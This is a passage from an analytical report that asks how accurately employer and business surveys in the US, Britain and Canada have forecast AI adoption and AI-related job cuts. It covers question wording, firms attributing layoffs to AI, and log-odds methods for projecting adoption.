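This gap exists in every survey of existing firms, but nobody has measured its size or even its direction for AI. It may be growing. Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, and that the projected number of new employers has risen further since early 2025. They also found that younger firms are more likely to use AI.

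The Atlanta Fed's panel has few young firms because the company that supplies its lists of firms is slow to spot new ones, and the researchers buy lists infrequently to save money, then take time to work through them. Buying lists more often would bring in firms sooner after they open.

If a firm closes, researchers can consult a business register and record its headcount as zero instead of dropping it. The British team already matches its panel to a database of company accounts. Only payroll or tax records can capture the jobs at firms that open after the survey.

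### What the question does

When a survey names a technology, respondents may attribute job changes to it that they would otherwise have attributed to sales or costs. Answers vary widely across several surveys from late 2025 and 2026. *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* describes a poll by Chief Executive magazine, and *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,006 executives. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) covers a survey of American chief executives by the accounting firm KPMG. Madhyamam's *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years* covers a survey by the consultancy Mercer.

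| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI has changed our headcount in the past three years | under 10% |
| Chief Executive | We have already cut headcount thanks to AI | 31% |
| Davenport and Srinivasan | We have cut staff in anticipation of AI | 60% |
| KPMG | We plan to cut staff this year because of AI | 9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI will reduce our headcount within three years | 26% |
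| Mercer | AI will lead to at least some job losses within two years | 99% |

The samples differ, so none of these gaps measures the effect of wording alone. But Mercer's result looks like a product of its wording. A single lost job would satisfy "at least some", and an executive could agree without expecting any job losses at their own company.

Employers should also say yes more often when a question covers a longer period, even if their answers are perfectly consistent. If a firm has a 10% chance of cutting staff in any one year, it has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five. The higher answer is reasonable for the longer period, but it becomes an error when someone quotes it as a forecast for next year, or when the question has no deadline and each respondent imagines a different one.

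The Atlanta Fed's trials show that the format of a question can change the answers. Offering ready-made ranges shifted firms' sales forecasts. Altig and colleagues also tried asking for future sales in dollars, and executives added or dropped a digit, or switched between thousands and millions, more often than when they gave a growth rate.

No known experiment has varied the wording of a question to employers about AI and jobs. Researchers could easily run one by asking a random half of an employer panel how AI will change their headcount, and the other half how their headcount will change and why, without mentioning AI. The difference in how often the two halves attributed changes to AI would show how much mentioning it had prompted that answer.

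When asked directly, the finance chiefs said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain from what the same people said AI had done to their firms' revenue and staffing, and got roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector. The researchers think the extra revenue is probably still to come, but the finance chiefs may instead have overstated the gain because they were asked about it directly.

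Asking employers only about layoffs understates job losses, because it misses the posts that firms leave unfilled. American employers hired 5.5 million people in March 2026 and laid off or discharged 1.9 million, according to official figures quoted by Gallup. A 1% drop in hiring would have meant 55,000 fewer hires that month, the same number of people as a rise of nearly 3% in layoffs.

HRTech Edge reports that in a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume.org, a job-search website, 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. Similarly, far more service firms in the New York Fed's results reported reduced hiring than layoffs. Survey designers can largely avoid confusing the two by asking separately how many people the firm dismissed, how many posts it left empty and how many it created.

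### Blaming AI, or denying it

Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" for investors. Adopting AI sounds better than admitting to hiring too many people. Gimbel, of the Yale Budget Lab, suggested to Fortune (2026) in February that blaming AI also lets companies avoid telling investors about trouble from tariffs or falling immigration.

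Between January 2025 and January 2026, headcount fell at 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large firms worldwide. S&P Global concluded that AI alone could not explain so many reductions.

Some managers admit to the practice. In the Resume.org survey, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. This is the most direct evidence available, but it comes from a commercial website's poll. The poll also counts managers, not layoffs, so it can't show what share of the cuts attributed to AI had another cause.

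If firms do this to please investors, it doesn't seem to work very well. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of announcements by listed American companies, in which the average change in share price after AI layoffs was close to zero. Pleasing investors could still be the motive, because managers may have hoped for a rise that never came, or the price might have fallen if they had blamed weak sales.

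Studies of public statements show that what firms say about AI can differ from what they do. Ma and colleagues analysed about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls and found that managers were consistently optimistic about AI, but that their optimism had no significant relationship to their firms' productivity. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines Chinese companies that talked about AI a great deal but invested little in it. Analysts' forecasts of these companies' earnings became considerably less accurate over the following four quarters.

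Firms also have reasons to deny that AI is replacing anyone. Ma found that employees' online reviews became sharply more negative about AI after their company announced layoffs because of it. In August 2026 executives at Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft denied that they were directly replacing workers with AI, according to Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026), which summarises a review by Axios. They may have said this to reassure their staff or because it was true.

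Since March 2025, New York State's form for giving notice of a mass layoff has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and employers who tick it must name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026 and none had ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that the companies that filed included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI.

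If each of the 160 companies had a 2% chance of reporting AI layoffs, the chance that none would tick the box would be about 4%. Either such layoffs were very rare in New York or firms were not reporting them. The form leaves room for underreporting because it doesn't define automation, and employers may not know whether they have to answer or whether AI has to be the only cause. Without clearer guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox," the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Newsweek (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

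From July 2027, a stricter rule in California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish totals every quarter. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August.

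These motives probably matter much less in confidential surveys. Professional forecasters sometimes distort their predictions to attract attention or protect a reputation, but Altig and colleagues see no reason to expect this from anonymous executives forecasting for their own firm. The New York Fed's surveys partly support this view. Service firms in those surveys greatly overestimated their AI layoffs, but the bank publishes only totals, so no investor could have rewarded them for it. Something other than a wish to impress people must explain most of that error. Still, an executive who has spent a year telling the board that AI will save money may repeat the claim in a confidential survey, out of habit or because they have come to believe it.

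If firms attribute ordinary layoffs to AI, AI appears to have eliminated more jobs than it did, and forecasts that exaggerated those losses look more accurate than they were.

### Cuts made before the technology works

Some firms cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Davenport and Srinivasan found this to be common. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in the newsletter theworkforward, quotes their figures: 39% of the executives had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts related to AI they had already introduced.

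Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the researchers' conclusion that cuts in anticipation of AI are thirty times as numerous as cuts from its actual use. That ratio seems to compare the 60% of firms that made cuts of any size in anticipation with the 2% that made large cuts because of actual use. Comparing only large cuts gives 21% against 2%, or about ten times as many. That gap is still wide, but it is based on the number of firms, not the number of jobs.

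The 60% is hard to reconcile with the more than 90% of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their headcount. Executives may not count a cut as an effect of AI if they made it before AI had changed anything. The two samples may also contain very different companies. Or "in anticipation of AI" may be so loose that it covers almost any cut at a company that is also buying AI. The third explanation would mean the 60% is far too high, and the published results don't rule it out.

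Other evidence suggests that such cuts happen, but it doesn't show how many there are. Ma found that some companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it. The research firm Forrester says that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature AI application ready to fill the roles, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*.

These layoffs count like any others in a forecast of employment, but they are misleading in a forecast of how fast AI spreads, because anyone who assumes AI has taken over the work will overestimate its use. The layoffs may also be temporary if the software performs worse than expected and the firm has to rehire. To identify them, a survey could include a follow-up question on whether an AI system, the remaining staff, or nobody does the work now.

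### Why sincere plans change

Firms most often depart from their staffing plans because demand changes. In the Chief Executive survey, 71% of the companies that added staff in 2025 cited rising revenue, and 59% of those that cut staff cited falling revenue, Allwork.Space reports. AI was the third most common reason for cuts.

Firms' expectations of demand also change quickly. In the Atlanta Fed's panel, a firm that forecast sales growth ten points above average typically forecast less than five points above average in its next response, two or three months later. Some of that change comes from errors in filling in the form, so firms' real expectations are probably steadier than their answers.

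Changes in demand can make an employer's forecast of AI's effect on jobs wrong in either direction. A firm that planned to replace ten clerks may keep them because orders have doubled. AI may itself increase orders if it lets the firm charge less. The Irish Times (2026) cites a paper that found companies using AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it, though firms that were already growing may have been more willing to adopt it.

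Researchers can reduce this problem by asking a conditional question, such as how many people the firm would need in a year if its sales stayed level. They would then score only the answers from firms whose sales stayed roughly level.

Delays make short-term forecasts too high. KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Axios that fitting AI into existing systems was proving slow and that most companies could not yet see a return on it. In the finance chiefs' survey, 42% of the firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025 thought the technology was too immature, and 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it. Nobody has measured how late AI projects typically run, but American industry took years longer to install robots than even the most cautious forecast of the early 1980s predicted.

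The technology may do less than a firm hoped. The research firm Gartner found that the companies reporting high returns from AI were not the ones that reported cutting staff because of it, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that at least some firms cut jobs because they expected savings that they did not get. It could also mean that the most successful firms used AI to sell more.

Employers have revised their expectations in both directions. The share of chief executives who told the consultancy EY-Parthenon that AI would reduce hiring fell from 46% in 2024 to 20% in a later survey of 1,200, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*. British firms in the Bank of England's panel became more pessimistic during 2025, and so did McKinsey's respondents between 2025 and 2026. The surveys cover different firms and periods, so they may not contradict each other,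 but a forecaster who relied on only one could have adjusted in the wrong direction for the others.

When technology arrives late but improves in the meantime, an employer's forecast can also be too pessimistic at first and too optimistic later. Suppose a firm with 100 workers plans to cut ten posts within a year by automating its invoices. The supplier delivers the software eight months late, but by then it can do more, so the firm eventually cuts 15 posts. The forecast was ten jobs too pessimistic after 12 months and five jobs too optimistic after 24. A researcher who checks only once will find only one of these errors, so researchers running a firm panel should compare each forecast with the firm's headcount at several dates and ask what changed in between.

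## What the surveys say about how fast AI spreads

Service firms in New York adopted AI at least as fast as they had planned, and perhaps faster, but they greatly overestimated how many of them would lay people off because of it. Forecasters who use employer surveys should therefore correct adoption plans separately from job forecasts, and possibly in the opposite direction.

### Adoption plans in New York

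The New York Fed's August surveys also show how many firms used AI and, in 2024 and 2025, how many planned to use it within six months.

| | Used AI, 2024 | Planned, 2024 | Used AI, 2025 | Planned, 2025 | Used AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service firms | 25% | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |
| Manufacturers | 16% | 16% | 26% | about a third | 51% |

The plans covered only six months, so although every plan was lower than the next year's figure, it is fairer to compare them with estimated use halfway between the surveys. If use rose at a steady pace, about 32.5% of service firms were using AI in February 2025, almost exactly the share that had planned to. By February 2026, about 50.5% were using it, well above the 44% that had planned to. Among manufacturers, the share using AI was about five points higher than the share that had planned to both times.

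The estimates depend on steady growth in AI use. Service firms' 2025 plans could have been exactly right if use rose by four percentage points up to February 2026 and by 17 in the following six months. Yearly figures can't rule that out, but growth would have had to quadruple suddenly.

The plans were not clearly more accurate than a naive forecast either. Extending the previous year's growth in a straight line gives 47.5% for service firms in February 2026, which is closer to the estimate than their plans were. For manufacturers it gives 31%, which is slightly further from the estimate than their plans were.

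Firms' plans may have understated later AI use partly because some firms kept using AI when they had not expected to. Of every 100 service firms in 2024, 25 used AI, but probably only about 19 of those planned to continue. If the other six had also continued, 38 firms would have been using AI instead of the planned 32, close to the 40 that reported using it a year later.

### The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey

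The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a better test because it is far larger and more frequent. It covers about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that each get the questions every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it thinks it "will be using" AI in the next six months. Existing users can say yes to both questions, so the expected share can be compared directly with the share that later reports using AI.

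Businesses overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), 6.5% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that use rose by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025. This means that about 5.7% of businesses used AI in September 2024, still below the share expected by that spring.

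The next table adds later forecasts. The figures for late 2025 come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and the last result comes from the trade publication TechInformed.

| When asked | Using AI | Expected within six months | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | About 5.7% in September 2024 |
| Start of 2025 | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% by the end of June |
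| Autumn 2025, old question | About 10% | About 14% | None, because the question changed |
| End of 2025, new question | About 18% | About 21% | Just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |

The last match may be a little less exact than it looks, because the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses were using AI on 3 May. Either use rose quickly in the following weeks or the two sources calculate the share differently.

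Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, tested the whole series for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and found that businesses adopted AI more slowly than expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that businesses' expectations were on average within two percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly by industry.

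A forecast of no change would also have missed by less than two points on average, because AI use was rising slowly. Goldschlag, an economist who previously worked on the survey, reports that it rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, or about 1.6 points every six months. The comparison is rough, since the researchers may have averaged over industries where use changed more.

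Businesses' expectations were most useful when growth in AI use sped up. Goldschlag found that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to climb faster in August 2024, about six months before actual use did. At the start of 2025, extending the 2024 trend would have given a usage rate of just under 8% by the end of June. About 9% of businesses expected to be using AI by then, and about 9% were.

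Highfill and Samuels describe a "learning curve", in which businesses get better at judging their own future use of AI. A simpler explanation is that businesses have not learned and always expect use to rise by two or three points. Their forecasts would then be too optimistic when use grows slowly and too pessimistic when it grows fast. They expected a rise of 2.7 points in 2023, about two points at the start of 2025 and about three at the end of that year. Three phases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

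The bureau already has the data for a better test. A business that answers in January gets the same questions 24 weeks later, so researchers could compare each business's plan with what it later reported. No published study that does this has been found. Nonresponse would still be a problem, because only about 10% of businesses answered during the winter of 2025–26.

### How a new question nearly doubled AI use

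Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounts and administration. Measured use jumped from about 10% to 17%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the change in wording.

Businesses' last forecast under the old question, that about 14% of them would be using AI by spring 2026, can't be checked because the question changed. Comparing it with the 18% measured at the end of 2025 would suggest that AI was spreading much faster than expected, but most of the difference came from the new question.

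A forecaster also can't repair the series by multiplying the old figures by a fixed number. Allen found that the new question raised measured use by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. The St. Louis Fed's economists tried to predict the effect from European surveys, in which about five times as many firms report using AI for any purpose as report using it in production. Applying that ratio to the last reading under the old question implied that about 45% of American firms were using AI for some purpose, more than twice what the new question measured. The cleanest solution would have been to ask a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months.

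The New York Fed made a similar change to its definition between 2024 and 2025, so some of the rise from 25% to 40% may come from the wording. A forecast that extends the rise could overstate how fast AI will spread.

Different surveys also give very different levels for the same country at the same time. Allen compares three results from late 2025:

- 18% of American businesses used AI.
- 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.
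- 78% of workers were at firms that used AI.

Part of the gap arises because most firms are small but most workers are at large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs. If 60% of these large firms and 18% of all the others used AI, about 18% of firms would use it, but about 42% of workers would be at a firm that did.

Allen considers differences of this kind the most important reason for the gap. But in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest figures. Much of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them, so forecasters should not compare plans reported in one survey with results from another.

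### Britain and Canada

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also asks businesses about current and planned AI use, but its figures can't be used for the same test. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 25% of businesses were using AI in late December 2025 and 15% planned to adopt some form of it within three months. The published summary does not make clear whether the 15% includes businesses that already used AI and planned to add another type.

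If all the businesses planning to use AI had been new users and had kept to their plans, 40% of businesses would have been using it by the end of March. In June, 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 35% of larger ones were using AI, according to the ONS, so the overall share was between the two. Either many businesses did not carry out their plans, or many of those with plans were already using AI. Extending a straight line through the earlier readings gives about 28% for June, which would have been a better forecast than adding 15 points.

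Canada has the same problem. Statistics Canada reports that 14.5% of businesses planned in the summer of 2025 to use AI over the next 12 months, and that 19.2% had used it in the past year by the second quarter of 2026. The plans look about five points too low, with a few months still to run. However, Li and Liu, in *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, describe the 14.5% as additional to the 12.2% that already used AI. In that case, the expected total was 26.7%, and the plans were more than seven points too high. The plans can't be judged too low or too high without knowing whether the 14.5% includes businesses that already used AI.

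### A forecast from August 2025

Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 wanted to predict what share of New York service firms would be using AI a year later. The forecaster would have had two yearly readings of that share, 25% and 40%, and the firms' plans, which extended only to February 2026.

Extending them in a straight line gives 55%. A straight line eventually passes 100%, though, and new technologies rarely spread at an even pace. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, fastest around the middle and slow again near the end. Forecasters can allow for this by working with the odds, which are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. For a share *p*,

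odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

At 25%, there are 25 users for every 75 non-users, so the odds are 1/3. At 40%, the odds are 40/60, or 2/3, so they doubled in a year. If they double again, they will reach 4/3, or four users for every three non-users, which is a share of 4/7, or about 57%.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. Continuing the growth in log-odds at the same rate therefore multiplies the odds by the same number each year. Doubling the odds adds 4.5 points to a share of 5%, 17 points to a share of 40%, and only five points to a share of 90%, which produces the S-shape.

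The actual share in August 2026 was 61%, so the log-odds forecast was four points too low and the straight-line forecast was six points too low. Multiplying the share itself by 1.6 again would have given 64%, slightly closer than either, but it would also have forecast more than 100% for the following year.

This is one case, and the change in the New York Fed's wording may have helped the result by inflating the first year's growth. Three other yearly series allow the same exercise. One is the British Chambers of Commerce survey, reported in IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Li and Liu report that Canadian use doubled in 2025, which implies a figure of about 6% for 2024.

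| | Use in 2024 and 2025 | Straight-line forecast for 2026 | Log-odds forecast for 2026 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York service firms | 25%, 40% | 55% | 57% | 61% |
| New York manufacturers | 16%, 26% | 36% | 39% | 51% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | 25%, 35% | 45% | 47% | 54% |
| Canadian businesses | 6%, 12% | 18% | 23% | 19% |

The log-odds forecasts missed by about seven points on average and the straight-line forecasts by about eight, so the choice of method hardly matters over one year. AI spread faster than either method predicted in three of the four series. The series are not independent tests, because they cover the same technology in the same year.

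If the odds that a New York service firm uses AI double again, 76% of these firms would use it in August 2027, or 79% if the odds grow as fast as they did in the latest year. Predictions for 2026 missed by four to 12 points, so a range of roughly 65% to 90% seems reasonable. The upper part of that range may be too high, because about half of the firms that did not use AI in 2026 told the New York Fed that it did not suit their type of work. If those firms never change their minds, the share using AI can't rise much above 80%, and growth should slow well before it reaches that level.

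Odds also make it possible to compare AI with earlier technologies that started from different levels. Goldschlag gives the shares for electricity and computers:

| | Change in share | Growth in odds per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, share of US factory horsepower | 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929 | 13% |
| Computers, share of US workers using them at work | 25% in 1984 to 50% in 1997 | 9% |
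| Generative AI, share of US workers using it at work | 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025 | about 30% |
| AI, share of US businesses (old question) | 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025 | about 65% |

By this measure, AI is spreading among workers about three times as fast as computers did. The comparison with electricity is less fair. Electricity's share of a factory's horsepower shows how much of the work it powered, while a business counts as an AI user if it used AI once in two weeks.

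### Recalibrating the layoff forecasts

Layoff forecasts need a large downward correction, but its size is uncertain. Among New York service firms, reported layoffs were 8% of expected layoffs in the first year and 31% in the second.

If 13% of firms in a future survey expect AI layoffs, multiplying that share by the two past ratios gives 1.1% and 4%, and multiplying it by their average gives about 2.6%. The 2.6% could be mistaken for a forecast, and the 1.1% and 4% for its range.

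That range is far too narrow. If the next ratio comes from the same process as the last two, it is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. A standard calculation that treats the logarithms of the ratios as random draws from a bell curve gives a 50% range of 0.7% to 6.5% of firms. The 80% range, 0.06% to 68%, is too wide to be useful as a forecast.

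Even these ranges assume that the process stays the same and that the two ratios are accurate. The first ratio may be based on only one firm that reported layoffs, and a second such firm would have about doubled it.

Chief executives surveyed by PwC reported about 52% of the reductions they had expected, and McKinsey's respondents reported about 44%. Census Bureau data allow a rougher comparison. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 6.1% of the firms that expected to use AI thought it would reduce their staff within six months. Two years later, the same survey found AI-related reductions at 2% of firms, which is about 33% of the expected share if the 2% refers to AI users.

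With five past ratios, the chance that the next one falls between the lowest and the highest rises to two in three. Applying these ratios to the 39% of McKinsey's respondents who expected cuts in 2026 gives a range of 3% to 20%. The true chance is probably lower than two in three, because the surveys asked different people about different kinds of job loss over different periods.

A ratio used to correct a forecast should also come from the same kind of question. The share of service firms that reported reduced hiring in 2026 was about 0.6 of the share that had expected it, double the ratio for layoffs that year. Applying the layoff ratio to a forecast of the share of firms reducing hiring would make the forecast much too low.

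### From having AI to changing the workforce

Surveys of AI adoption measure only whether a firm has started using AI. Most of its staff may not use AI until long after that, and even then the firm may not change how many people it employs.

Among the New York service firms that used AI in 2026, the median share of workers using it was 17%. For manufacturers it was 7%. Here is what the New York Fed's results imply for every 100 service firms:

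- 61 used AI.
- About 9 had hired fewer people because of it.
- About 8 had hired extra people because of it.
- Two or three had laid people off because of it.

If the firms were all the same size and the average equaled the median, about 10% of service workers would be using AI (61% × 17%). The true share could be much higher, because a few firms where nearly everyone uses AI would raise the average but not the median. Workers' answers show a similar difference between trying AI and relying on it. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

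Adoption has grown much faster than depth of use. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the share of British businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from about 12% to 35%. The average number of AI technologies that these AI-using businesses used rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of them told the ONS that they used AI extensively. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found in 2026 that 57% of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

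Most firms that hand tasks over to AI have not changed their headcount. In the winter of 2023–24, 27% of American firms using AI said it was doing tasks their workers had done before, but only 2.6% said it had reduced their staff, and 2.8% said it had increased their staff. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 85% had replaced only a small number. Two years later that share had fallen to 71%, so AI was replacing somewhat more tasks at such firms, but staff reductions were still rare.

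In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Once the researchers controlled for those two factors, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were not significantly more likely to report a reduction. The number of functions using AI and the investment in changing operations might therefore give early warning of job losses. For example, a firm where every employee drafts letters with a chatbot may be further from cutting jobs than one that has rebuilt its billing department around AI. But these are correlations, and firms that were already planning to shrink may also be the ones that invest in AI.

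The share of AI users that lay people off because of AI may change as adoption spreads, so it would be a mistake to estimate job losses by multiplying adoption by a fixed rate. If that share stayed at 4%, a rise in adoption from 61% to 76% would raise the share of all firms with AI layoffs from 2.4% to 3%. But it could fall if late adopters use AI less than early ones, or rise if early adopters are extending AI to more departments.

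### Will firms keep overestimating job cuts?

The overestimates may continue, because they have appeared in surveys by different organisations and several of their causes don't depend on how capable the software is. Firms may still be slow to reorganise, keep staff because orders have risen, or leave posts empty instead of dismissing people. Employers also expected machines to take over tasks much faster after 2018 than they later reported.

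The Atlanta Fed (2026) also thinks its survey-based estimates of AI's effect on total employment are too negative, partly because they leave out the extra demand that higher productivity will create.

However, not every survey shows a large overestimate. In December 2025, 5% of British businesses planning to adopt AI expected it to reduce their headcount, while 4% of existing users said it had. In June 2026, just under 7% of medium-sized businesses and a slightly smaller share of small ones reported a reduction. The June figures cover AI users in general, not only the firms that had planned to adopt it, so they are an imperfect test of the plans. But they show no sign that British planners overestimated how often AI would reduce headcount.

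The argument for abandoning the old ratios is that the technology has changed. The ratios come from forecasts made between 2023 and mid-2025, when a typical firm using AI needed an employee to prompt a chatbot and check each answer. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A tool that speeds up ten minutes of work in each hour may never eliminate a whole job, because the employee is still needed for the rest of the work, but a system that completes whole assignments could let a manager leave a job unfilled or close a team. The ratio for layoffs in New York also nearly quadrupled in a year, though very few firms account for the change.

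The old ratios between expected and actual job cuts can still hold as AI becomes more capable, because managers know about AI agents too. If better AI doubles both the share of firms expecting cuts and the share that make them, the ratio stays the same. McKinsey's respondents did expect more cuts in 2026 than a year earlier, as large organisations expanded their use of agents. The ratios become misleading only if AI improves faster than managers expected when they answered. This is plausible, since New York firms underestimated their own use of AI in 2025.

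Firms also have to trust an agent before they give it an employee's work. They need to connect it to their systems, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and check enough of its output to know how often it fails. This takes time even if the agent is excellent. Agents' performance on day-long software tasks is also a better guide to what will happen to programmers than to nurses or shop assistants.

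For forecasts of up to a year, the old ratios are probably still the better starting point. But a forecaster should give some weight to the possibility that firms will do everything they say. Suppose 13% of firms expect layoffs, and the forecaster puts an 80% chance on the old average ratio of 0.2 and a 20% chance on every planned layoff taking place. The expected share is

80% × 2.6% + 20% × 13% = 4.7%.

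More than half of that comes from the less likely case. Getting the 20% right therefore matters more than refining the past ratios, and two years of New York data aren't enough to settle it. If the share of employers reporting layoffs in the next comparable survey is close to the share that expected them, that would be a strong reason to raise the 20%.

### Which questions to use, and how far ahead

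The best survey question for forecasting AI use over the next six months comes from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks, in the same words, whether they will be using AI. The gap between expected and current use is more useful than the expected level, because it widened about six months before adoption sped up in 2025. The gap is less reliable within a single industry, where Goldschlag puts the standard errors at one to three points, about as large as many of the expected changes. At the end of 2025, businesses in finance and professional services, which were already heavy users, underestimated how much their AI use would grow over the next six months.

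For a 12-month forecast, past growth in actual use is a better basis than plans that cover only six months. A forecaster can extend that growth in log-odds, allow for an error of about ten points either way, and adjust the forecast if the latest six-month expectations suggest faster or slower growth. For jobs over the same 12 months, plans to reduce hiring deserve more weight than plans to lay people off, although the evidence for this is a single year of New York results.

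No AI survey yet has a tested record of predicting job changes two or three years ahead. The most useful measures are probably those of how deeply firms use AI, particularly the number of business functions that use it, the share of staff who use it and how much firms have spent on changing their operations. These measures describe what firms have already done, and a firm where only a few people in one function use AI is unlikely to replace many people soon. Executives' three-year forecasts of job cuts are worth recording, but forecasters should put wide ranges around them until the first ones can be compared with actual job changes.

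The next adoption plans due to be tested are from spring 2026, when about 22% of American businesses expected to be using AI by the autumn. About 18% were using it in April. The bureau has not changed the question since then, so the plans can be compared with actual use.
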